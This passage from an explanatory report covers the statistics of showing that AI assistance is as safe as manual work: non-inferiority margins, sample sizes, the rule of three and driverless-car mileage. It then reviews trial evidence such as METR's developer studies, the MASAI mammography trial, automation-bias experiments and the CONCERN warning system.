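Researchers can also lose the manual baseline because people refuse to work manually. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, ran into this problem while testing whether AI speeds up programmers. In its first trial, from February to June 2025, experienced developers listed tasks from their own open-source projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), although the developers believed that AI had made them faster.

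METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that tasks took 18% less time with AI among the ten developers who had also been in the first trial, and 4% less among the new ones. Both confidence intervals include zero, and METR considers the results unreliable because so many people avoided working without AI. Some developers declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those who did said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One participant finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without it.

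A trial understates the AI's benefit if developers hold back tasks on which AI would help. Suppose all tasks take equally long by hand, and AI halves the time for 40% of them and makes no difference to the rest. The true saving is 20%. If developers hold back half of the tasks on which AI helps, those tasks make up only a quarter of what remains, and the measured saving is 12.5%. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) tries to correct for this kind of selection in METR's data. Using assumptions that deliberately favour large effects, it estimates a saving of about 20%, compared with about 6% in the uncorrected results.

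METR's pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably made the problem worse, but the problem began before the cut. A developer from the first trial writes in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study* that they had already held back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI.

Both trials measured speed, not safety, but the same thing could happen on a hospital ward. If the nurses who rely most on an AI refuse to work without it, the manual group will consist of nurses who have kept up their skills. Manual work will then look safer than it would be for the whole staff, and the AI will look worse than it is. If nurses agree to work by hand only with easy patients, the comparison will leave out the patients for whom the AI matters most.

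METR is considering several other designs. Researchers could set the tasks, so that participants can't withhold any. They could run shorter, more intensive trials and pay more. They could also assign each person to work either with AI or without it throughout, but METR expects that even more people would then refuse to take part.

Set tasks are the most promising of these for safety-critical work, because many pilots and nurses already train in simulators. An employer could include some cases without the AI in every training session and record the results. This would give staff regular practice for when the system fails and give the employer an up-to-date manual baseline from everyone, including people who would never have volunteered to work without the AI.

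## How much evidence is enough to show equal or better safety?

Suppose 5 of 100 nurses make a dangerous error when working by hand, and 8 of another 100 make one when working with an AI. The difference is not statistically significant, but that doesn't show that the AI is as safe as manual work. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true differences reasonably compatible with the results, runs from an error rate about 4 percentage points lower with the AI to one about 10 points higher, which would be nearly triple the manual rate.

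Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results*, call treating a non-significant difference as evidence of no difference one of the most widespread misinterpretations in science. This error also favors developers who run small studies, because the fewer people they test, the less likely a real difference is to reach significance. *Replication of null results* (Pawel, Heyard and colleagues, 2024) similarly points out that researchers who repeat an experiment can virtually always get null results in both studies if the samples are small enough.

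### Superiority, non-inferiority and equivalence

To show that an AI is safe enough, researchers have to rule out a loss that would matter. Let *d* be the error rate with the AI minus the error rate by hand, so a positive *d* means that the AI makes the work more dangerous. Let Δ be the margin. Each test starts from a null hypothesis, which the researchers try to reject:

| Test | Null hypothesis | The test succeeds if the 95% interval for *d* | Conclusion |
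|---|---|---|---|
| Superiority | *d* ≥ 0 | lies wholly below 0 | The AI is safer |
| Non-inferiority | *d* ≥ Δ | lies wholly below Δ | Any loss of safety is smaller than the margin |
| Equivalence | *d* ≤ −Δ or *d* ≥ Δ | lies wholly between −Δ and Δ | Any difference, in either direction, is smaller than the margin |

These readings follow the European Medicines Agency (EMA) draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) and give each test at most a 2.5% chance of succeeding when it shouldn't. For equivalence, Tomek and colleagues use a 90% interval, which raises that limit to 5%.

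HFES's phrase "equivalent or improved safety" calls for a non-inferiority test rather than an equivalence test, because an AI that is much safer also meets the standard. Schumi and Wittes (2011) explain in *Through the looking glass* that a developer can then test for superiority, using the same confidence interval, without a statistical penalty.

They also describe an odd result. With a margin of one point, an interval from 0.2 to 0.8 passes the non-inferiority test, but it lies wholly above zero, so the AI is clearly more dangerous than manual work. A drug with this result might still be worth having if it is easier to take, but it is hard to call such an AI "equivalent or improved". Developers should therefore publish the interval and not just the word "non-inferior".

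Unlike in most trials, carelessness in a non-inferiority trial makes it easier for researchers to get the result they want, because anything that makes the two groups more alike shrinks the difference between them. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* (2020) reports that if 10% of participants switch to the other group's treatment, the chance of wrongly declaring non-inferiority can rise from 2.5% to between 8% and 10%. Nurses in a control group who secretly use a chatbot have the same effect.

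EMA therefore expects researchers to show that their trial could have detected a difference if there was one. Drug researchers can do this by adding a placebo group. An AI developer could add a group that works with a deliberately weakened AI, in a simulator so that nobody gets hurt. If the trial can't distinguish that group from the others, its failure to find a loss of safety is weak evidence that there was none.

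### Who should set the margin?

If people working by hand make errors in 5% of cases, even a margin of one percentage point allows almost a fifth more errors, or up to 10,000 extra in a million cases. The developer has a strong reason to prefer a wide margin, since doubling it cuts the required size of the trial by three quarters.

EMA wants researchers to set the margin before the trial and justify it by what the loss would mean for patients, and it recommends consulting experts or patient representatives. It also rejects two arguments that might tempt AI developers. Researchers can't justify a wider margin by saying they expect the product to have other advantages, such as saving time. And if no affordable trial could rule out an important loss, they should say so instead of choosing a margin they can afford to test.

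Schumi and Wittes doubt that the judgement of doctors or patients alone will satisfy regulators, who may want the margin to be based on data. For safety-critical AI, the regulator should probably set the margin after hearing from the people who would bear the extra risk. EMA's draft and FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials* (2016) both cover medicines, so applying them to AI in a cockpit or car takes some judgement.

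Margins in medicine have often been generous. Gladstone and Vach (2014), in *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, collected 174 trials with published margins. Where the outcome was success or failure, the median margin was ten percentage points. They then simulated each trial and found that requiring new treatments to pass would screen out some of those that were worse than the old one, but far from all. If 69% of new treatments were worse to begin with, the median share of passing treatments that were worse was 56%. If half were worse to begin with, the average share was 36%.

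Small losses can also build up over successive products, which drug researchers call biocreep. Suppose manual work has an error rate of 5%, and each new version of an AI adds 0.3 points to its predecessor's rate. The first version would pass a trial with a one-point margin and 10,000 cases in each group about 60% of the time. If five versions in a row pass, each tested against the one before, the error rate rises to 6.5%, which is 1.5 points worse than manual work and outside the original margin.

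For drugs, *A victim of its own progress* (2026) recommends basing the margin partly on the original trials of the older drug against placebo. The equivalent for AI is to compare every version with manual performance from before the first version came into use. All the versions would then share a single margin of one point. This comparison requires a good record of the earlier manual performance.

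### How many cases does a trial need?

With *n* cases in each group and an error rate of *p* in both, the measured difference between the groups has a standard error of √(2*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). The trial has a 90% chance of passing if the margin is 3.24 standard errors wide. That is 1.96 for the one-sided 2.5% significance level, plus 1.28 for the 90% chance of passing, known as the power. Solving for *n* gives:

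*n* = (1.96 + 1.28)² × 2*p*(1 − *p*) / Δ²

For an error rate of 5% and a margin of one percentage point, the required sample size is 10.5 × 0.095 / 0.0001, or about 10,000 cases in each group. With a two-point margin, it is about 2,500 in each group.

These figures assume the AI makes no difference to safety. If it lowers the error rate by half a point, about 4,200 cases in each group are enough for the one-point margin. If it raises the rate by half a point, which is still within the margin, the trial needs about 42,000 in each group. A developer who is confident the AI improves safety can therefore plan a smaller trial, but the trial will probably fail if the developer is wrong.

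*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a significance threshold of *p* < 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05 for novel claims about the effects of AI, because early studies set precedents and researchers have many ways to analyse their data. Under this threshold, such trials would need about 70% more cases at 80% power and about 59% more at 90% power, where 10,000 cases would become roughly 16,000.

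The paper allows less strict thresholds for direct replications and for preregistered studies with more than 1,000 people in each group. A large non-inferiority trial might therefore avoid the stricter threshold, while a small laboratory study would not. These rules are sensible for claims that an AI is safe, but dismissing signs of harm because they missed the stricter threshold would be dangerous. If nurses make more lethal errors with the AI and *p* is 0.02, the hospital should act. The paper's advice to treat *p*-values as a scale, with labels such as "suggestive" and "strong", allows for acting on such a result.

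### Why 10,000 cases from 100 nurses are not 10,000 cases

The formula assumes that the cases are independent, but a nurse who trusts the AI too much will do so repeatedly. Statisticians measure how similar a nurse's cases are with the intraclass correlation ρ, which is 0 if cases from the same nurse are no more alike than cases from different nurses, and 1 if they are identical. When each nurse handles *m* cases, the sample has to be larger by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ.

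If 100 nurses in each group handle 100 cases each and ρ is only 0.05, the factor is 5.95, so each group's 10,000 cases carry about as much information as 1,700 independent ones. Giving the nurses more cases barely helps, because 100 nurses can never provide more information than 2,000 independent cases (100/0.05). To match 10,000 independent cases at 100 cases per nurse, the trial needs about 595 nurses in each group.

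Radiology has a design for this problem, the multi-reader, multi-case study. Several doctors (the readers) each judge the same set of scans, with and without the AI. The analysis treats both the readers and the scans as samples from larger populations, because the AI may help some doctors more than others and may help more with some scans. With *R* readers and *C* scans, the variance of the AI's measured effect is roughly:

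σ²(readers)/*R* + σ²(scans)/*C* + σ²(rest)/(*RC*)

The first term doesn't shrink when researchers add scans. Suppose the AI's effect on the error rate varies between doctors with a standard deviation of three percentage points. With ten doctors, the standard error can't fall below 0.95 points, even with a million scans. Testing a one-point margin with 90% power would take at least 95 doctors. A study with ten doctors may be able to detect a large benefit, but it can't rule out a small loss.

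These studies also tend to use a much higher proportion of scans with cancer than a clinic would see, which gives researchers enough tumours to study. Researchers can then report missed tumours and false alarms in healthy patients separately. The overall error rate in such a set is a poor guide to the error rate in the clinic.

### A separate sample for when the AI is wrong

If the AI is wrong in 5% of cases, a trial with 10,000 cases per group includes only about 500 per group where the AI is wrong. If people make errors in a quarter of those 500, the smallest margin the trial can test with 90% power is about nine percentage points. The trial could therefore pass easily overall and still miss a serious loss of safety in the cases where the AI is wrong.

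Waiting for more errors to occur naturally is very slow. Testing a two-point margin at this error rate takes about 9,900 cases of AI failure in each group, or nearly 200,000 ordinary cases. Researchers therefore have to plant failures and use a separate sample for them. If only each person's first failure counts, even a ten-point margin takes about 400 people in each group. Few developers can test a smaller margin, and the rest should say plainly that they could have missed a smaller loss.

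A non-inferiority test is fair only for failures that people can recognize in time. For other failures, researchers should use the sample to measure how much worse people do with the AI system than by hand.

Requiring an AI to pass in both conditions doesn't increase the risk of approving an unsafe system, but it makes a safe one more likely to fail. If two separate tests each have 90% power, a safe system has only an 81% chance of passing both. Planning each test for 95% power raises that chance to about 90%, but requires 24% more cases.

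### The rule of three

Many of the worst harms won't happen even once in a trial of 10,000 cases. As with usability problems, a harm with a true risk of *p* per case has a (1 − *p*)^*n* chance of not appearing in *n* cases. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, give the exact answer, 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). A simpler version comes from taking logarithms:

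*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

For small risks, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the upper limit is about 3/*n*, which is known as the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons for samples of more than 30. If a hospital has used an AI on 3,000 patients without a death, the risk of death is probably below one in 1,000, which would still allow up to 1,000 deaths in a million patients.

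The rule also applies to subgroups of a sample, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains for drugs. If 100 of the 3,000 patients had kidney disease, the upper limit for them is 3%. A single death raises the limit from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*.

### Hundreds of millions of miles

In *Driving to Safety*, a report from the research organization RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied this reasoning to driverless cars. In 2013, American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles. Driverless cars would have to cover that distance without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to drive that far.

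| What the test has to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No worse than human drivers, if no events occur | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The cars' own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| 20% better than human drivers, with 80% power | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The figure of 275 million miles is the most famous and the most optimistic. Cars that killed people half as often as human drivers would have only a 22% chance of driving that far without a death. Even cars ten times as safe as human drivers would have about a one in four chance of causing at least one death over that distance.

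Kalra and Paddock note that a non-inferiority test would take fewer miles if the cars were expected to be safer than people. By their formula, if the cars are 20% safer and the margin allows them to be 20% more dangerous, the required distance falls from 11 billion miles to about 2.8 billion. They also warn that the human death rate changes over time. It was higher in 1994, at 1.73 per 100 million miles, so a car that matched the drivers of one decade might be less safe than those of the next.

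A larger fleet of two thousand cars could cover 275 million miles in under eight months. But a company would be unlikely to run that many cars without passengers, so most of the evidence would be gathered after the public had started using them. Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers can't prove safety by test-driving alone before release.

### Ways to manage with less

The simplest way to reduce the miles needed is to count surrogate measures, such as injuries or hard braking, instead of deaths. Counting injuries cuts the 11 billion miles to 161 million. This assumes that the AI changes the rate of deaths in the same proportion as the surrogate. Human drivers have about 174 reported crashes for every death, but an AI might prevent thousands of minor crashes and still fail to detect pedestrians at night. If it halved the number of crashes but the remaining ones were twice as deadly, the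 number of deaths would stay the same.

The closer a surrogate measure is to the harm, the safer it is to assume that it predicts the harm, so serious injuries are better evidence than hard braking. Meeting existing regulations is weaker evidence than either. Blumenthal and Fraade-Blanar (2020) point out that an automated car could comply with every federal safety standard and still "drive headfirst into the nearest wall".

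Simulation lets developers test dangerous situations as often as they like, but they then have to weight each situation by how often it occurs on real roads. Suppose another car cuts in once every 1,000 miles, and the AI crashes in one of 100,000 simulated cases. That is one crash per 100 million miles. If a pedestrian steps out once every 100,000 miles and the AI crashes in one of 500 simulated cases, that adds two crashes over the same distance, for a total of three. But if pedestrians actually step out three times as often, the total is seven. The method assumes that developers know these frequencies, have thought of every important situation, and have a simulator that behaves like the real car and the people around it. If a driver is supposed to take over, the simulator must also reproduce the behavior of a driver who has stopped paying attention.

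Developers can also use Bayesian statistics to combine test results with earlier evidence. Suppose a new car is either half as deadly as human drivers or twice as deadly, and experts consider these equally likely. After 100 million miles without a death, the probability that it is the safer kind is 84%. If the experts had already been 90% sure that it was the safer kind, based on design reviews and tests of similar cars, the probability would be 98%.

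The result depends heavily on where the 90% came from. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) uses a deliberately pessimistic form of this method. In its example, earlier evidence reduces the death-free miles needed from 275 million to 69 million. But if 43 deaths occur, it requires 10 to 20 times as many miles as the usual methods to support the claim.

Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, object to this kind of pessimism and argue that it is "better to be candid than conservative". An exaggerated estimate of the AI's risk can lead a hospital to keep a manual method that is probably more dangerous. They are right when the decision maker has no stake in the result, but a developer who profits from approval is likely to choose assumptions that favor it. A regulator therefore has good reason to insist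 on pessimistic assumptions, or to have someone else choose them.

Sequential testing lets researchers stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. They can't just check the *p*-value every day, because someone who keeps looking will eventually find a "significant" result even if there is no effect. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) uses a method that works like betting. The tester starts with one dollar and bets against the null hypothesis on each case. If the hypothesis is true, the bets don't make money on average, so the chance of ever reaching 20 dollars is at most 5%. The tester can stop at any time and reject the hypothesis if the total has reached 20 dollars.

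For example, the null hypothesis might be that nurses using the AI make errors in at least 5% of cases, while the tester bets on 3%. Each correct case multiplies the money by 0.97/0.95 and each error multiplies it by 0.03/0.05. The tester reaches 20 dollars after 144 cases without an error, or after about 600 if the true rate is 3%. A fixed-size test would need only 59 error-free cases, so being able to stop at any time requires more cases.

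This method assumes that the AI stays the same during the test and that results arrive quickly. Deaths are just as rare under this method, so it helps much more with common errors than with rare harms. Zhou and colleagues also let testers search for weaknesses by choosing cases as they go, and sometimes reach a conclusion after 20 cases. Such a search can't measure average safety, because the tester picks hard cases on purpose. Passing it shows that the AI is sound only if the tester was good enough to find a weakness if there was one.

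That leaves staged release, in which a few people use the system under close watch and more join if all goes well. Aviation works this way, according to *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014). An aircraft might make only 1,000 test flights before certification, while the Airbus A320 series had flown over 62 million times. The regulator needs to be confident about only the first six months of a small fleet, and those months then provide evidence for a larger one. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a similar scheme for automated cars, "confidence bootstrapping", which bases each stage on a pessimistic estimate of the chance of getting through the next period without a failure.

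A clean record by itself justifies only modest growth. If we initially treat every failure rate as equally likely, 1,000 flights without an accident give a 91% chance that the next 100 will also be accident-free, but only a 50% chance for the next 1,000. Aircraft makers can expand faster because they also have strong evidence from design and inspection. AI developers usually have less of this evidence, and a software update may make the old record less relevant to the new product.

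Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, accept that developers may have to release self-driving cars before they know how safe the cars are. They consider this tolerable if the expected safety is acceptable and feedback from the road quickly reduces the uncertainty. This approach assumes that someone notices the harms, reports them honestly and has the power to stop the release.

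Regulators should set the stopping rule in advance. Suppose a regulator will halt a fleet if it causes three deaths in its first 50 million miles. Cars as safe as human drivers would trigger the rule only about 2% of the time. But cars five times as deadly would not trigger it about half the time, so the regulator also needs to watch injuries and near misses.

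## What have tests with doctors, nurses and patients found?

One of the largest randomized tests of people working with a medical AI was in breast screening. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every mammogram, although the great majority of the women are healthy and many countries are short of breast radiologists. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) tested whether an AI could pick out the mammograms that need only one reader.

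### One radiologist instead of two

Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported reading or to ordinary double reading. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, describes how the AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score. If it was 8 or higher, the AI also marked suspicious areas, which the radiologists looked at only after reading the image without the marks. They always made the final decision about calling a woman back for more tests.

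Sixteen radiologists at one hospital read all the mammograms, and each rolled a die before a session to decide which group's to read. This simple, sensible precaution meant that the same people read for both groups, so differences in their skill mostly cancelled out. But 14 of the 16 had more than five years' experience, and only those with more than two years could read alone, so the trial is weak evidence about a clinic staffed by beginners. Although the trial tested the AI on about 53,000 women, only 16 radiologists were involved in testing how radiologists work with it.

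| | With AI | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI also cut the number of readings by 44%. According to Lång and colleagues, the saving among the first 80,000 women would amount to 4.6 months of one radiologist's time, assuming a reading rate of 50 mammograms an hour.

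The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between two screenings or within two years of a woman's last one. These cancers generally have a worse outlook than those found at screening, and they include cancers that radiologists missed. The researchers had decided in advance to tolerate up to 20% more of them with the AI. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*, report that the rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The AI narrowly passed, because the upper end of the interval had to be below 1.20.

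The rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026) describes this as a 12% reduction, but a difference of 11 cancers could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.41). The results are compatible with anything from a third fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The increase in cancers found at screening is much more certain.

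Lång and colleagues considered both interval cancers and the radiologists' workload when they chose the 20% margin. The European Medicines Agency's draft guideline would not allow this for a drug. A screening programme has more reason than most to consider workload, because a shortage of radiologists can delay diagnoses. Even so, it would be clearer to set the margin by the harm to women alone and then argue separately that the time saved justifies a small loss.

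Finding more cancers is good only if some of them would have become dangerous. Among the first 80,000 women, radiologists found 41 more cancers with the AI than without it, and 22 of these were in situ, meaning they had not spread into the surrounding tissue. Some in situ cancers never cause illness, so finding them can lead to needless surgery. Finding these harmless cancers also raises the measured sensitivity. With the same rate of interval cancers but no extra cancers found at screening, sensitivity would have been about 76% instead of 80.5%. But Gommers and colleagues found that sensitivity was higher for invasive cancers too, so the whole gain is unlikely to consist of harmless growths. *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that none of the trial's three main analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

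The trial included women unless they opted out, and Sweden's ethics authority waived written consent. The screening invitation and text-message reminders mentioned the study and linked to a fuller description, and women could decline at their appointment. Of the first 80,160 women, 127 (0.2%) refused. The participants were therefore almost exactly the women who attend screening, which is rare in medical research. However, the low refusal rate may also mean that many women never read the description. Lång and colleagues don't say whether the radiologists, whose mistakes the trial also counted, could refuse.

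The researchers planned a safety check after 80,000 women. They could have stopped the trial if radiologists with the AI had found only 3 cancers per 1,000 women instead of the usual 5. The radiologists found 6.1. This check would have come late for a harmful system, because at 3 per 1,000, radiologists would already have missed about 80 cancers that double reading normally finds among the 40,000 women in the AI group. The researchers also monitored how many women were called back throughout the trial, because a fall could have been an early sign of missed cancers.

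### Cancers with a low score

MASAI compared two ways of running a screening programme. It provides much less evidence about what happened when the AI gave a woman with cancer a reassuring score. In the safety check, radiologists still found six cancers among the 30,464 women with low scores (1 to 7). The check came too early to show how many cancers they had missed in this group.

Lång and colleagues meant to use automation bias. They expected a low score to make radiologists less likely to raise a false alarm and a high score to make them less likely to miss a cancer. They concluded that the scores caused no harmful bias, because false positives were equally common in both groups, at 1.5%. But the false-positive rate can only show harm from radiologists believing high scores too readily. A radiologist who trusts low scores too much will miss cancers, and will probably cause fewer false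 positives. Lång and colleagues also warn that overreliance could grow once people come to regard the AI as safe.

The 82 interval cancers don't settle the question either. Some were probably invisible at screening or hadn't started to grow. In earlier studies with the same version of the AI, 45% of interval cancers followed mammograms that scored 10, so more than half followed mammograms that only one radiologist would have read in MASAI. To find out whether the low scores did any harm, researchers would need to know how two radiologists did on similar mammograms without the AI. MASAI can't show this, because the AI never analysed the control group's images.

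The missing comparison might still be possible, since the researchers planned to store the mammograms to test newer algorithms. If they also ran the original algorithm on the control group's images, they could compare the rate of interval cancers among low-scoring women in the two groups. Random assignment should have made those women similar, so a higher rate in the AI group would suggest that one reader who had seen the low score was worse than two readers who had not seen it.

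### Wrong advice given on purpose

Until someone does that, the best evidence comes from experiments in which researchers write the wrong advice themselves. In the best-known one, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a rating supposedly from an AI. The first ten ratings were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust them, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

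| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference when the AI's suggestion was right, but when it was wrong, the very experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely to be correct as the inexperienced ones. The very experienced group averaged more than 15 years' experience, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*. Dratsch was surprised that wrong suggestions affected this group at all.

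Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so the 12 with wrong suggestions may have been harder to rate than the rest. That could explain part of the fall, but hardly all 60 percentage points. A wrong rating also doesn't necessarily mean a missed cancer, since the suggestion may have been only one category too high.

AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports another experiment, in which readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% when the AI failed to flag a cancer. Eye tracking showed that they looked at the cancer less often and for less time. This makes it less likely that they examined the area properly and then deferred to the AI. If they didn't examine it properly, asking radiologists to think harder about whether they agree with the AI would not help much, because they can't reconsider what they haven't properly looked at. MASAI's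 rule that radiologists read the image before seeing the marks is a better precaution, although they still saw the score.

Training doesn't protect doctors from bad advice either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomized trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had taken a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its answers critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as conventional sources. Half got the original recommendations, and the other half got recommendations with serious errors in three of the six cases.

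Physicians offered the original recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those offered the altered ones scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). This figure includes the three cases in which both groups had sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the errors lowered scores by an average of about 28 points in the cases that contained them. The effect on physicians who read the bad advice may have been larger, because consulting ChatGPT was optional and only about 70% did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

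Both groups had an AI, so this trial can't show that bad advice is worse than no advice. Morey, Rayo and Woods's experiment with nurses is better evidence of that because it included people working without AI.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* was a follow-up trial of a way to reduce the harm. The 72 AI-trained physicians received recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. Half of them also saw ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy, and a traffic light and a score that rated each recommendation. Their diagnostic reasoning scores were 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half's (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

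The traffic light combined ratings from three other language models, so it could help only if those models detected the errors. They may be good at detecting errors that researchers have added to a sound answer. But when ChatGPT makes a mistake by itself, other models may make the same one, and the light would then be green for a wrong diagnosis. The next trial should use real errors. It should also report the cases in which the light was wrong, since physicians might trust a bad recommendation with a green light even more than one with no light.

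Explanations have been less successful than warnings about accuracy. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarizes a randomized study by Jabbour and others in which systematically biased AI made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and a visual explanation didn't remove the effect. It also cites a study in which explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained errors.

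### How often does bad advice do harm?

Dratsch and colleagues made 30% of the suggestions in their main set wrong, and half were made wrong in the trial in Pakistan. A hospital would soon stop using a system that was wrong this often. The same weakness does less harm with a better AI because fewer of its suggestions are wrong.

*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which pathologists read lung samples with and without an AI called PulmoFoundation, whose errors occurred naturally. The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings (2.3%). Accuracy fell with the AI in 32 readings, and in 12 of those (0.2% of all assisted readings) the pathologist had adopted the AI's mistake. Accuracy improved with the AI more often than it fell.

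The 12 readings are 10% of the 120 AI errors, but this isn't fair evidence that pathologists resist bad advice far better than radiologists, because an AI can only mislead a pathologist who would otherwise have been right. If the samples that fooled the AI were also hard for people, pathologists working alone might have got only 40 of the 120 right. The AI would then have misled them in 12 of 40 cases, or 30%. Developers should report both kinds of figure, because a hospital can use the 0.2% to estimate how many patients will be harmed and could use the 30% to judge how much protection the pathologist provides.

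This difference in frequency explains how the results of MASAI and the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues can both be right. Suppose a wrong suggestion lowers a very experienced radiologist's accuracy by 37 points, as in the table, and the AI is wrong 2.3% of the time. The average loss is less than one percentage point, and a small benefit in the other 97.7% of cases would outweigh it. A trial of the whole programme can therefore give a good result even if radiologists are poor at catching the AI's errors. The programme would become less safe if a change, such as a new type of scanner, made those errors more common. MASAI used only one type of mammography machine, so it can't show how well the radiologists would cope with such a change.

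### Fewer deaths on 74 hospital units

The experiments with planted errors all measured only judgements about a written case or an image, but a trial of an AI called CONCERN measured deaths. CONCERN predicts which hospital patients are getting worse by analysing how nurses keep their records. A nurse who is uneasy about a patient checks on them more often and at unusual times, sometimes before the patient's pulse or blood pressure changes. Every hour, CONCERN turns these patterns into a risk score that the whole care team can see.

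The researchers randomly assigned whole hospital units to have CONCERN or not, a method called cluster randomization. If they had assigned individual patients, the same nurses would have cared for patients with and without scores, and what they learned from the scores might have changed how they treated everyone. However, 60,000 patients in 74 units provide less information than 60,000 independent patients would.

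NEJM Clinician reports that 0.55% of patients died in hospital on units with CONCERN and 0.95% on the others, or one death fewer for every 250 patients. The main results were:

| Outcome | Change with CONCERN |
|---|---|
| Risk of death | more than 35% lower |
| Length of stay | more than half a day shorter |
| Risk of sepsis | 7.5% lower |
| Transfer to intensive care | about 25% more likely |

These figures come from *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*, a press release from Columbia University Irving Medical Center, which led the trial. The raw death rates differ by 42%, so the 35% figure is presumably adjusted for differences between the units or their patients.

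The transfers show why deaths are better evidence than the events leading up to them. The trial's plan, *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support*, listed unanticipated transfers to intensive care among the bad outcomes the system was supposed to reduce. Transfers increased instead, and if the researchers had counted only transfers, CONCERN would have looked harmful. But fewer patients died, so the most likely explanation is that doctors moved patients to intensive care while there was still time to help them.

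Ratings of past cases are even less direct measures of what matters to patients. A nurse's rating of an old case as worrying doesn't show whether the nurse would have called a doctor, whether the doctor would have come, or whether the treatment would have worked. A death rate reflects all of these steps, as well as the harm from false alarms, such as delayed care for a patient who has to wait while the team attends to someone who is stable.

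One trial is weak evidence that other hospitals would see a third fewer deaths. NEJM Clinician points out that earlier warning systems based on vital signs have had mixed results. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites a sepsis model already in use that scored 0.63 when outsiders tested it, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. CONCERN may help less in hospitals where nurses keep sparser records. Nurses could also come to rely on the score and make fewer extra checks when it is low, which would leave CONCERN with less evidence to use. A year-long trial may be too short to reveal this.

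Like CONCERN, an AI that reads heart traces has been tested for its effect on deaths. *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* describes a trial with 39 physicians and 15,965 hospital patients, in which the AI warned the physician if a patient's risk of death was high. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the alert group had died, compared with 4.3% in the control group. The confidence interval for the hazard ratio, which compares the rates of death, runs from 0.70 to 0.99, so the true benefit could be almost nothing.

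Trials of this kind also have weaknesses that experiments with written cases don't. They don't show why the AI helped, and their results combine the patients it identified correctly with those it missed. They are slow as well. MASAI enrolled its first women in April 2021 and reported interval cancers in January 2026, when the AI it had tested was almost five years old. Lång and colleagues hope to estimate the effect of updates by running newer algorithms on the stored mammograms, but this wouldn't retest the radiologists.

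### Language models in the clinic

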